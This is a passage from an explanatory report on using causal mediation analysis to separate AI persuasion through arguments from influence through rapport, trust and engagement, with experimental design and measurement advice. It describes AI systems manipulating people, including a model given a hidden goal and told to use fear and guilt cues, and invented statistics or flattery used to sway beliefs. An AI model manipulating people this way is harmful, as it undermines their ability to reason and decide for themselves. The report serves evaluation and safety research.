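# Causal mediation analysis of AI persuasion: separating argument from rapport, trust and engagement

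## What a persuasion experiment shows and what it leaves out

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for dividing a cause's effect among the routes through which it works. Medical researchers use it to study how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure, for example, and social scientists use it to study how a message changes minds. In research on AI persuasion, the cause is a conversation with an AI system, and the effect is a change in what a person believes or chooses.

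An AI system that argues for a policy can influence people through the reasons, claims and evidence it offers. This report calls that the argument channel. The system may also influence people through rapport, trust or engagement, because it is pleasant to talk to, seems trustworthy, or holds their attention for longer than they intended. This is the relationship channel. An ordinary persuasion experiment measures the combined effect of both channels.

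### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest such experiments so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement of opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged between 2 and 10 turns with a model, and then rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for a fixed position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the mean final rating in the treatment group minus the mean final rating in the control group. In the average condition it was 9.4 points, after conversations that lasted about nine minutes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of this size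 to someone mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

The control group's task varies from study to study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had control participants chat about autumn. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had them turn over static information cards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI or a human persuader, so both groups received arguments. These designs answer different questions, and the choice between them matters a lot when the aim is to separate the effect of argument from the effects of rapport, trust and engagement.

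All of them measure influence given that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez and colleagues tested how much the effect depends on that condition. One overt conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. For eight weeks, another group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view whenever the subject came up naturally, and their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Four in ten people in that group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. A large effect in the standard experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much persuasion occurs in daily use, though it is good evidence about what happens once the argument starts.

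### Potential outcomes and the total effect

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer instructs an old model and a new one to argue for the same policy. Participants rate the policy from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to talk to one of the models, and then rate the policy again. The new model moves attitudes 8 points further than the old one.

Saying that the new model caused those 8 points makes a claim about conversations that never happened. One participant might finish at 70 after talking with the new model and at 61 after talking with the old one. Statisticians call these two numbers her potential outcomes, and the difference between them, 9 points, is the effect of the new model on her. Nobody can observe this effect, because if random assignment gives her the new model, the evaluator sees the 70 but not the 61.

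The average effect is within reach, because the draw takes no account of anyone's potential outcomes. Apart from chance, the people who talk with the old model resemble the people who talk with the new one in every respect, including how they would have responded to either. Their mean final rating can therefore stand in for the mean that the new-model group would have had with the old model. Write Y(new) and Y(old) for a person's two potential outcomes and E for the average over people:

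total effect = E[Y(new) − Y(old)] = E[Y among those assigned to new] − E[Y among those assigned to old] = 8

The left-hand side contains quantities that nobody can see together, and the right-hand side contains two ordinary averages. Randomization justifies the step between them.

That step doesn't use the rating from before the conversation, but the rating makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in where people began. It cannot replace the comparison group, because people sometimes change their answer just from thinking about a question twice.

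Dropout can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. If the new model annoys the people most opposed to its position so much that they quit, the results from those who remain will overstate how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. Their main results held when they replaced each missing final rating with that person's starting rating.

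An experiment that passes these checks supports a causal claim about the new model as a whole. The 8 points include the effect of everything the new model does differently, such as better evidence, a warmer tone, longer replies, and quicker answers to objections. The calculation is so reliable because it doesn't depend on which of these differences produced the effect, but for the same reason it can't separate them.

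### Mediators, confounders, and direct and indirect effects

Suppose the participants also rate, from 0 to 10, how much rapport they felt with the AI. The mean rating is 6 with the new model and 4 with the old. Rapport is then a candidate mediator, something the AI changes that may also change the attitude. The indirect effect through rapport is the part of the 8 points that occurs because the new model raised rapport, and the direct effect is the part that does not pass through rapport.

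The term "direct effect" is slightly misleading because it covers every route except the named one. When the named route is rapport, the direct effect includes better arguments, greater trust and anything else the evaluator did not single out. A large direct effect on its own therefore does not show that arguments produced it.

Because models were assigned at random, the experiment shows that the new model raised rapport by 2 points, just as it shows the model's effect on attitudes. It doesn't show how much those 2 points of rapport changed attitudes, so the ratings don't establish that the new model is more persuasive because people like it more. If each extra point of rapport moves attitudes by 1 point, then 2 points of the 8-point effect on attitudes pass through rapport. If each moves attitudes by 3 points, 6 of the 8 do, and if rapport has no effect on attitudes, none do. The same three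 figures, 8, 6 and 4, fit all of these cases. This arithmetic assumes that a point of rapport has the same effect on everyone and with either model.

If people within one arm who felt more rapport also changed their attitudes more, that would not show that rapport caused the change, because the experiment did not assign rapport at random. An agreeable person might warm to any chatbot and also give way to any argument. Agreeableness would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the mediator (rapport) and the outcome (attitude change). It would make the two correlated even if rapport had no effect on attitudes.

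*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined whether an AI's warmth and its tailoring of replies to the user's context affected persuasion through emotional trust and trust in the AI's competence. Warmth and tailoring had significant direct effects on persuasion, while the indirect effects through both kinds of trust were close to zero. Agreeable participants reported more trust of both kinds, so agreeableness would be a confounder if it also influenced persuasion. People who knew more about AI reported less trust in its competence, but the study found no association between that knowledge and persuasion. The researchers included such traits in their model to account for possible confounding. However, they measured trust rather than assigning it, so the near-zero result depends on whether they included the traits that influence both trust and persuasion.

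### Why the comparison is another persuader

The hypothetical evaluation compares the new model with an old model that argues for the same policy. A chat about an unrelated topic, such as autumn, would be a more familiar control. It would work well for measuring the total effect, but not for measuring how much influence passes through the argument.

That question requires imagining a participant who talks with the new model but hears arguments only as strong as those the comparison conversation would have given. If the comparison is with the old model, we can easily picture the new model's manner combined with the old model's case for the policy. But a chat about autumn contains no case for the policy, so argument strength is undefined there and we have no value to assign to the imagined participant.

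Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, would be zero in the autumn chat if the evaluator counts only claims about the policy. But to match that value, the new model would have to argue for a policy while asserting nothing checkable about it, which is far from anything the model would do. The accuracy and relevance of the claims also couldn't be matched, because the autumn chat would have no claims to assess.

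The change of subject affects rapport less, since people can feel rapport with a chatbot that talks about leaves. Static cards of the kind Akbulut and colleagues used contain arguments but offer no conversational partner to feel rapport with. Using a second persuader as the comparison provides both arguments and a partner. Hackenburg and colleagues made one such comparison between two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed in post-training, the tuning a developer applies after a model's initial training. The later release moved people 3.5 points further.

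The drawback of this choice is that the 8 points measure only the difference between the persuaders, so any effect the two models share drops out. If each gains 5 points by being likeable, those 5 points cancel, and no analysis of this comparison will recover them. An evaluator who also wants to know the new model's overall influence can add an arm with an unrelated chat and use it only to estimate the total effect.

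### Why evaluators want the split

Suppose two candidates to replace the old model each move attitudes 8 points further than it did. The first uses better evidence and leaves people better informed. The second exploits people by making them fond of it, so that they accept claims they would otherwise have questioned. Both get the same persuasion score.

Training or instructions can change what a model says without detectably changing how persuasive it is. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on the most persuasive of their earlier dialogues, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points while persuasion rose by a statistically insignificant 0.26. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear and guilt. On public policy, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies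 with that instruction and 8.8% without it, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Someone who saw only these outcomes would have had little sign that manipulative replies were more than three times as common in one group. There may still be a difference too small to detect, and the instruction did change some outcomes in finance and health.

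Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how they influence people. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence that a person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI that gives someone the facts for a sound healthcare decision with one that uses fear to pressure them into a harmful one.

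The two channels do not correspond exactly to legitimate and illegitimate influence. A made-up statistic persuades through the argument channel, and trust in a source with a good record can be a sensible reason to believe it. Knowing the channel narrows the question of legitimacy, but someone still has to check whether the claims were true and the trust was deserved.

Developers and regulators both have rules on manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added a harmful manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains the current wording. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative abilities could let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in specified high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".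 "Additional" means relative to a world without generative AI. The threshold covers misuse, meaning people using the model to cause harm, and Google describes it as exploratory and open to substantial change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the threshold.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is a legal prohibition, and it applies only when several conditions hold at once. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, lists them:

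- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Under the Act, the distortion must come about by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the prohibition applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, subject to similar conditions about distorted behavior and significant harm.

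Both rules concern a result produced in a particular way. The 8 points in the invented evaluation measure only part of that result, because Google's threshold mentions behavior as well as belief and the Act's prohibition depends on behavior. They also don't show whether the new model changed minds by impairing people's judgment or by giving them better reasons. A mediation analysis can provide evidence on this if the evaluator can define argument and rapport and measure each.

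## Defining and measuring argument, rapport, trust and engagement

The relationship channel combines rapport, trust and engagement, which researchers often measure together although a person can have one without the others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rapport as a feeling of close and harmonious connection with a machine, and trust as a willingness to depend on another party even though that could turn out badly. Engagement is how much a person takes part in the conversation and attends to it. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot but doubt everything it says about tax, rely on its figures without liking it, or spend an hour arguing with it.

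Researchers need to decide how to classify some cases before they code transcripts. If the AI cites the finance ministry, the participant's trust in the ministry belongs to the argument channel because the citation is part of the evidence, while trust in the AI's own word belongs to the relationship channel. If the AI praises a question and then answers it, the praise belongs to the relationship channel and the answer to the argument channel, even in the same sentence.

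### False arguments and deserved trust

The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues took from El-Sayed and colleagues, does not match the two channels. Suppose the new model in the invented evaluation makes up a pilot scheme in which the policy cut child poverty by 40%. A participant thinks the figure over, finds it relevant and changes her mind. Her reasoning may be faultless and the influence passes entirely through the argument channel, yet the model has manipulated her by misrepresenting the facts. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most theories of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The trickery theories fit this case best. In Claudia Mills's version, a manipulator knowingly offers "faulty arguments, disguised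 as sound".

An evaluator can check whether a claim in a transcript is false more easily than whether the model knew it was false, so a definition that doesn't depend on the persuader's knowledge is better for measurement. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition qualifies because it is based on the likely effect of the AI's output on people's decision-making. Trickery theories also qualify if their only test is whether a reason is objectively bad.

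Checking claims one at a time will still miss some manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, although the two statements carry the same information. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make an AI more persuasive. They also regard arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow as manipulation masked as rational persuasion. A model that produces thirty accurate statistics in nine minutes might come close to this kind of manipulation.

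Trust can be a good reason to believe something. Suppose a participant gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% chance. If a source that answers such questions correctly nine times in ten says yes, she should become 90% confident of yes. If the source is right only six times in ten, she should become only 60% confident. If flattery from the less reliable source made her 90% confident, she would be making a mistake. A trust rating doesn't separate this mistake from justified trust, so an evaluator who wants to do so has to compare people's trust in the AI with how often its claims are correct.

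Charm is harder to classify. In his survey, Noggle notes that charm offensives seem manipulative, although it isn't clear that they involve trickery. Dressing up for a job interview is also a non-rational influence, but hardly anyone objects to it. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound health evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session.

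### The central and peripheral routes

Readers may want to match the two channels to the central and peripheral routes of the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. People on the central route judge a claim by the quality of its arguments, while those on the peripheral route respond to other cues, such as the speaker's authority. The central route requires both the motivation and the ability to examine the message. People are more motivated when buying a house than when buying detergent, to use an example from *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002).

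The same channel can work through either route, because the routes describe what happens in the listener and the channels describe what the AI supplied. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) includes the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. A list of twelve points may therefore sway a participant who barely reads it, simply because there are twelve. In that case, the argument channel works through the peripheral route. A careful participant may also weigh the AI's track record as evidence, which is central-route processing. Other theories separate the routes less sharply. The heuristic-systematic model allows careful thought and mental shortcuts to operate at the same time, and the unimodel treats arguments and source cues as inputs to a single reasoning process.

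A large effect through the argument channel does not prove that people thought carefully, because they may have responded only to the number of claims. An evaluator can test this by varying the quality of the claims while holding their number constant. People who respond only to the number should be persuaded about equally by good and bad claims.

### What makes an argument strong

Researchers who vary argument quality need a standard for it, and the usual one is circular. Petty and Cacioppo defined a message as strong if its arguments produce mostly favorable thoughts in people told to think about it, and weak if they produce mostly unfavorable ones. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected that this definition guarantees that strong arguments will persuade attentive people better than weak ones. Reporting that they do is like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".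 If an experiment failed to show this difference, researchers would conclude only that they had picked the wrong arguments or failed to get people to think about them.

A mediation analysis can be circular in the same way. If coders score the AI's arguments by how convincing they are, the scores will tend to predict attitude change whether or not the reasoning caused it. A reply that won people over with charm would get a high argument score, and the analysis would attribute the effect of its charm to argument.

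Researchers can score an argument by an independent standard, without reference to its effect. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* used a method by Schellens and Verhoeven, which identifies the type of each argument and then applies a fixed set of questions to it. If the argument explains some result, the questions include whether there is reason to doubt the result and whether something else could explain it. Two judges applied the method to Petty and Cacioppo's 18 arguments for a compulsory final exam at American universities. The "strong" arguments received favorable answers to 90% of the questions and unfavorable answers to 3%, compared with 71% and 25% for the "weak" arguments. The arguments labeled "strong" because they provoked favorable thoughts were therefore also better reasoned, at least in this small set about one exam. This gives some reassurance about the older experiments,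 which used written messages, but less about studies of chatbots, because a chatbot can convey warmth and arguments in the same reply.

"Quality" also combines two properties. Areni and Lutz's *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* separates how likely a policy is to have some consequence from how desirable that consequence is. An argument that an exam will make students anxious may be well supported and still be a poor reason to introduce the exam. Participants in their experiment noticed only that the consequences described in the strong arguments were more desirable. The two judges who worked through Schellens and Verhoeven's questions also found differences in likelihood. Ordinary readers seem to spot an unattractive consequence more easily than a gap in the reasoning, which is a good reason not to substitute participants' ratings for an independent assessment.

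### Measuring the argument

The simplest measure is claim density. Coders need rules for counting claims, including whether "it cut poverty by 40% in two years" is one claim or two and whether a repeated claim counts again. Claim density doesn't measure accuracy, so evaluators should report both. For example, if the old model makes 20 claims with 90% accuracy and the new one makes 30 with 70% accuracy, the new model makes more accurate claims (21 versus 18) but also more false ones (9 versus 2).

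Experts or an AI judge can code an argument's quality without rating how convincing it is, using questions like those of Schellens and Verhoeven. Is the claim true? Does it bear on the policy? If the claim were true, would the conclusion follow, or is there another plausible explanation? Does the source have the expertise, and does it have a stake in the answer?

The third measure, the participant's own rating of the arguments, records a reaction to the AI's messages, whereas claim density is a feature of the messages themselves. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that researchers should define the features of a message by what it contains and treat participants' reactions as possible mediators. In the paper's example, a researcher writes a long message and a short one and asks participants how long each seemed. The messages differ in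 length even if participants notice no difference. Claim density and perceived argument quality may lie on the same causal path, since more claims may make the case seem stronger, which may then change the participant's attitude. An evaluator who treats them as separate channels and adds up their indirect effects may count the same influence twice.

Perceived quality also varies among people who read the same argument. If readers who rate an argument highly change their minds more, that does not show that arguments with higher average ratings are more persuasive. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* describes this inference as a common mistake in communication research. In its example, researchers find that people who are more absorbed in a story are also more persuaded by it, and infer that more absorbing stories are more persuasive.

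### Measuring rapport and trust

Researchers usually measure rapport and trust by asking participants about them. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate the chatbot on five-point scales after the conversation. Participants rated whether it was knowledgeable, which is close to trust in its competence, and whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision, which is close to trust in its motives. Enjoyment of the conversation is closer to rapport. The item labeled "engaging" reads "The AI chatbot engaged with what I was saying", so it measures how responsive the chatbot seemed rather than how engaged the participant was. Evaluators should choose a scale by its wording because its label can suggest the wrong channel.

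Evaluators can also measure trust through behavior. If trust is a willingness to depend on the AI, they can offer participants the chance to check one of its claims and record who does. This avoids some of the problems of self-report, though people may also skip the check because they are in a hurry.

Most rapport scales run from no rapport to a lot of it, which leaves out active dislike. There is plenty of dislike in the transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues built in a 2024 study to argue people out of conspiracy theories that participants had named. Beliefs weakened after the conversations. Brown, Wardle and Scales later read the public transcripts to see how participants resisted. They report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) that some people dismissed the arguments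 because the bot seemed gullible to them. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Others believed that liberals program all AI chatbots. This kind of resistance mattered most among the people most invested in their theory.

Wardle and colleagues conclude that researchers who don't measure people's view of the chatbot beforehand may credit its arguments with effects that depend on that view. They also found that DebunkBot, without being told to, often used the techniques of motivational interviewing, a counseling method built on open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries. Such replies argue and build rapport at the same time, so measuring only one would be misleading.

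The transcripts can't show how much any of this changed beliefs. Participants who trust the bot have less reason to say so than those who are angry with it, and a participant may call the bot naive because its argument has already failed to persuade him. Asking participants what they think of chatbots before the conversation would at least rule out the second possibility.

### Engagement and how much argument a person hears

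Engagement can be measured by turns, words, minutes or attention, and these measures often give different results. A participant may spend nine minutes reading closely or doing something else. Long messages from the participant may express interest or anger. The AI's word count reflects the argument more than the participant's engagement. To measure attention, an evaluator can record whether the chat window stayed in view and later ask the participant to recognize a claim from their conversation.

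People who stay in a conversation longer also hear more claims. Suppose both models make 3 claims per turn, but participants take 8 turns with the new model and 5 with the old, so they hear 24 claims instead of 15. An evaluator who counted only total claims would attribute any resulting persuasion to the new model's arguments, even though it makes no more claims per turn and has only kept people talking longer. Counting only turns would lead the evaluator to attribute the persuasion to engagement and overlook the 9 extra claims. The evaluator should record turns and claims per turn separately, and decide before seeing the results whether the effect of claims that people heard only because they stayed counts as argument or engagement.

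Fixing the number of turns removes this difference, although the models may still differ in how much they say per turn and how closely people read it. Setting only a minimum, such as the five turns Akbulut and colleagues required, doesn't remove it because people can still talk longer with one model than with the other.

### How measurement goes wrong

Akbulut and colleagues asked for participants' final beliefs, then invited them to take actions such as giving up part of a bonus, and only then asked them to rate the AI. This order prevents the rating questions from influencing the belief and behavior measures. But it is poor for mediation analysis, because someone who has just given money on a chatbot's advice has a reason to think well of the chatbot, so high rapport may be a result of the persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* examined a similar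 question for messages that appeal to fear. Its first two data sets, with 202 and 204 people, favored the view that people's ratings of a message lead to persuasion. Both were cross-sectional, so the result depends on which statistical model fitted better, not on observing which changed first.

Putting the rapport question before the final attitude question creates the opposite problem, since a participant who has just said that she likes the AI may feel pressure to agree with it. Researchers can detect both problems by randomly assigning participants to rate rapport before the attitude question, after it, or not at all. If average attitudes differ between the group that rated rapport first and the group that never rated it, the rapport question changed the attitude answers. If average rapport differs between the two groups that rated it, either answering the attitude question or the delay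 changed the rapport answers. Neither comparison shows whether rapport or the attitude changed first during the conversation, because both had already changed by the time it ended.

The wording of a question can also change the answers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge an imagined conversation with a political campaign. Describing its purpose as persuasion instead of information lowered trust in the organization behind it, and so did describing the campaigner as an AI. They did not test survey questions, but a question such as "How much do you trust this AI while it tries to persuade you?" mentions both the AI and its persuasive purpose, so it could plausibly lower trust as well. Asking how reliable the information seemed would be safer.

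A general sense of having been convinced can raise all of a participant's ratings. In Akbulut and colleagues' health study, participants rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable, less helpful, less enjoyable and more repetitive than in the finance and policy studies. When the chatbot had no explicit instructions to manipulate, its average knowledge rating was 2.78 out of 5 for health, 4.06 for finance and 4.32 for policy. The chatbot may have been worse in all these ways, and the researchers suggest that its safety guardrails on health made it less engaging. But a poor overall impression would produce the same pattern. To check, coders can count repeated arguments in the transcripts. If the repetition ratings differ but the counts don't, the ratings probably reflect the overall impression. An evaluator can also ask about something that should be the same in both arms, such as how easy the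 chat window was to read. If the people who changed their minds most also rate the window more highly, the evaluator has reason to doubt their other ratings too.

AI judges also make errors, which can create a false difference between arms when the error rates differ. Suppose both models make 20 claims per conversation. The judge finds 90% of the new model's claims, which appear in numbered lists, but only 70% of the old model's, which appear in long paragraphs. The evaluator sees 18 claims against 14 and wrongly concludes that the new model argues more densely. If the judge had missed 20% in both arms, both counts would have been 16, which is too low but equal. Errors that are equal in both arms can still distort an estimated indirect effect, usually by shrinking it.

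### What to measure before, during and after

| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some days before the conversation, if possible | Trust in AI, expectations of chatbots, agreeableness | The conversation cannot have changed them, and the delay makes it less likely that the questions influence later answers |
| Just before | Attitude to the policy, knowledge of it | They give the starting point for each person |
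| During | Transcript with time stamps, each side's words, whether the chat window is in view | They allow independent measures of argument and engagement |
| Halfway, for a random part of the sample | One short question on rapport or trust, and one on the attitude | They show what had changed before the second half began |
| Just after | Attitude, behavior, rapport, trust and perceived argument quality, with the order randomized as above | They reveal effects of the order itself |
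| At the end | Recognition of claims from the conversation, interest in checking one, guesses about the study's purpose | They cannot affect the answers that matter most |

The halfway questions interrupt the conversation and may change it, so only part of the sample should get them. Comparing final attitudes with and without the questions shows how much the interruption affects attitudes.

### Validating an AI judge

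Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to find manipulative cues in their policy conversations, and its accuracy depended heavily on the test material. On clear examples that two to five outside experts had labeled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues (recall), and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained the cue (precision). They also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. On this set, accuracy fell to 57.3% and precision to 69.9%.

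Experts and lay raters did not agree with each other either. In a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement was −0.046 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, notion of the cues than lay raters have. That may be so, but 0.15 is still very low, and when experts hardly agree with either the judge or lay raters, the definition of the cues probably needs work before the judge does. The hard set also cannot show how many cues the judge misses in ordinary conversations, because it contains only replies that the judge's predecessor had flagged.

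For a mediation study, the evaluator should draw replies at random from each arm and add examples of anything rare. At least two people should code each reply independently, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the participant changed their mind. If they can't agree, the evaluator should rewrite the definition and start again with new replies. The judge then codes replies that weren't used to write its instructions, and the evaluator reports the judge's precision and recall for each arm separately, since a good overall figure can hide a gap like the one above.

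The judge should see as little as possible of the participant's side of the conversation when it scores argument quality. A message such as "you've convinced me" reveals the outcome, and a judge that reads it may give the preceding argument a higher score. Tone can also bias the scores. To test for this, the evaluator can have the judge score the same arguments written in a warm and a cold style. Any consistent difference is an error, and it would lead the analysis to attribute some of rapport's effect to argument.

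A sensible target for this check is a few hundred human-coded claims per arm, drawn from many different conversations. If people identify only 100 claims in each arm and the judge finds 90 in one and 80 in the other, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The true margin is wider still because claims from the same conversation tend to resemble one another.

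## Choosing which direct and indirect effects to estimate

An evaluator with good measures of rapport and argument still has to decide what "the part of the effect that passes through rapport" means. Statisticians have several exact definitions, and depending on which is used, rapport's share of the new model's 8-point advantage can be 25%, 37.5% or 62.5% in the same data. The three figures are correct answers to different questions about the model.

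### Natural direct and indirect effects

The variable t is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. M(t) is the rapport a person would feel with model t, and Y(t, m) is the final rating they would give the policy if they talked with model t and felt rapport m. A person who talks with model t ordinarily feels rapport M(t), so the total effect is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Splitting the total requires an outcome somewhere between these two. Take the participant who would finish at 70 with the new model and 61 with the old one, and suppose she would feel rapport of 8 with the new model and 6 with the old. Now imagine that she talks with the new model but feels only the 6 points of rapport that the old one would have evoked, and finishes at 67. This in-between outcome is Y(1, M(0)). From 61 to 67 only the model changes, so those 6 points are the natural direct effect on her. From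 67 to 70 only her rapport changes, so those 3 points are the natural indirect effect. Averaged over everyone:

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined effects of this kind in 1992. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl called them natural because each person's mediator takes the value it would have had anyway, not one a researcher chose.

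Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients treat the headaches with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to eliminate the headaches wants to know whether the drug would still work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Similarly, a developer who plans to remove the new model's extra warmth wants to know how much of the 8-point advantage would remain if each person felt only the rapport that the old model evokes. The natural direct effect answers both questions.

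No experiment can produce the in-between outcome exactly, because nobody can observe how much rapport a person would have felt with the other model. Robins and Greenland pointed out that researchers would have to test the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Even that would fail in persuasion research, because the first conversation may already have changed the person's mind. Estimates of natural effects therefore depend on assumptions that no experiment can fully check.

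### Why the reference arm matters

Suppose final ratings follow this equation, where T is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old, and R is rapport:

Y = 50 + 3T + R + 0.5TR

Assume that it correctly describes cause and effect, and that people differ only in their starting points and in how much rapport they feel. Mean rapport is 4 with the old model and 6 with the new. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of rapport depends on the model. A point of rapport adds 1 point to the rating with the old model and 1.5 with the new one, perhaps because good evidence counts for more when it comes from an AI that people like. The equation gives four average ratings:

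| | Rapport that the old model evokes (4) | Rapport that the new model evokes (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 54 | 56 |
| New model | 59 | 62 |

The total effect is 8 points, from 54 to 62. Changing the model first raises the outcome to 59, so the direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect, from then changing rapport, is 3. Changing rapport first raises the outcome to 56, so the indirect effect is 2 points and the direct effect is 6.

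They also correspond to different decisions. Removing the new model's extra rapport would reduce its persuasive effect by 3 points, whereas giving the old model that extra rapport would increase its effect by only 2.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, recommend choosing the split according to which effect is in doubt. An evaluator who assumes that other routes matter and asks whether rapport adds anything should change the model first, which gives the split of 5 and 3. One who assumes that rapport matters and asks whether anything else does should change rapport first. An evaluator who assumes neither should report both splits. Evaluators who suspect manipulation usually want to know whether rapport adds something to the arguments, so the split of 5 and 3 will often suit them.

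Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the old treatment in place, so it is 2 in this example, but many later authors use the same name for the 3. Someone who takes both definitions from Pearl's paper gets a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 2, which add up to only 7. A study should therefore print the formula next to the name.

### Holding rapport at one level

The controlled direct effect compares the two models when everyone feels the same amount of rapport, m:

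controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a paper Robins published in 1986. In the running example, the effect at rapport level m is 3 + 0.5m points, so it is 3 points at zero rapport, 5 at a rapport of 4, and 8 at the top of the scale.

The controlled direct effect suits rules that apply to everyone. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a city whose injury prevention program works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. The city now plans to set every heater to a safe temperature and wants to know whether the program would still prevent injuries. A regulator might likewise require all political chatbots to use the same flat style. If that brought everyone's rapport down to the same level, the controlled direct effect at that level would be the new model's remaining advantage. This effect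 also requires weaker assumptions than the natural effects do, and researchers can estimate it with experiments that set the mediator.

The controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect, because we can block the route through rapport by holding rapport constant, but we can't block all the other routes in a similar way. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a remainder, called the "portion eliminated", that isn't necessarily an indirect effect. Suppose the new model evoked no more rapport than the old one, so that mean rapport was 4 in both arms. The total effect would be 5 and the controlled direct effect at zero rapport would be 3. The remaining 2 points would arise even though rapport didn't change, because the new model's other features work better on people who feel some rapport. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect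 Effects* (Miles, 2022) notes that the portion eliminated can be used to detect mediation or interaction but not to tell them apart.

The question "What would remain if the developer removed warmth?" is therefore too vague. If rapport with the new model fell to the old model's level, the new model would keep a 5-point advantage. If both models lost all rapport, it would keep a 3-point advantage. If only the new model lost all rapport, it would fall 1 point behind, averaging 53 against the old model's 54. Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers with questions like this to start from the two situations they want to compare, even if the resulting contrast is neither a direct nor an indirect effect.

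Even a well-specified question is about an idealized change that affects only rapport. In practice, a developer who makes a model less warm may also shorten its replies or make its explanations harder to follow, and the estimate won't include those side effects.

### The four-way decomposition

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a decomposition that shows where the different answers come from. It separates what is due to mediation, to interaction, to both, and to neither. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for any reference level of the mediator. With zero rapport as the reference, the 8 points divide like this:

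| Component | Formula | Points | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] | 3 | The new model's other features, without any rapport |
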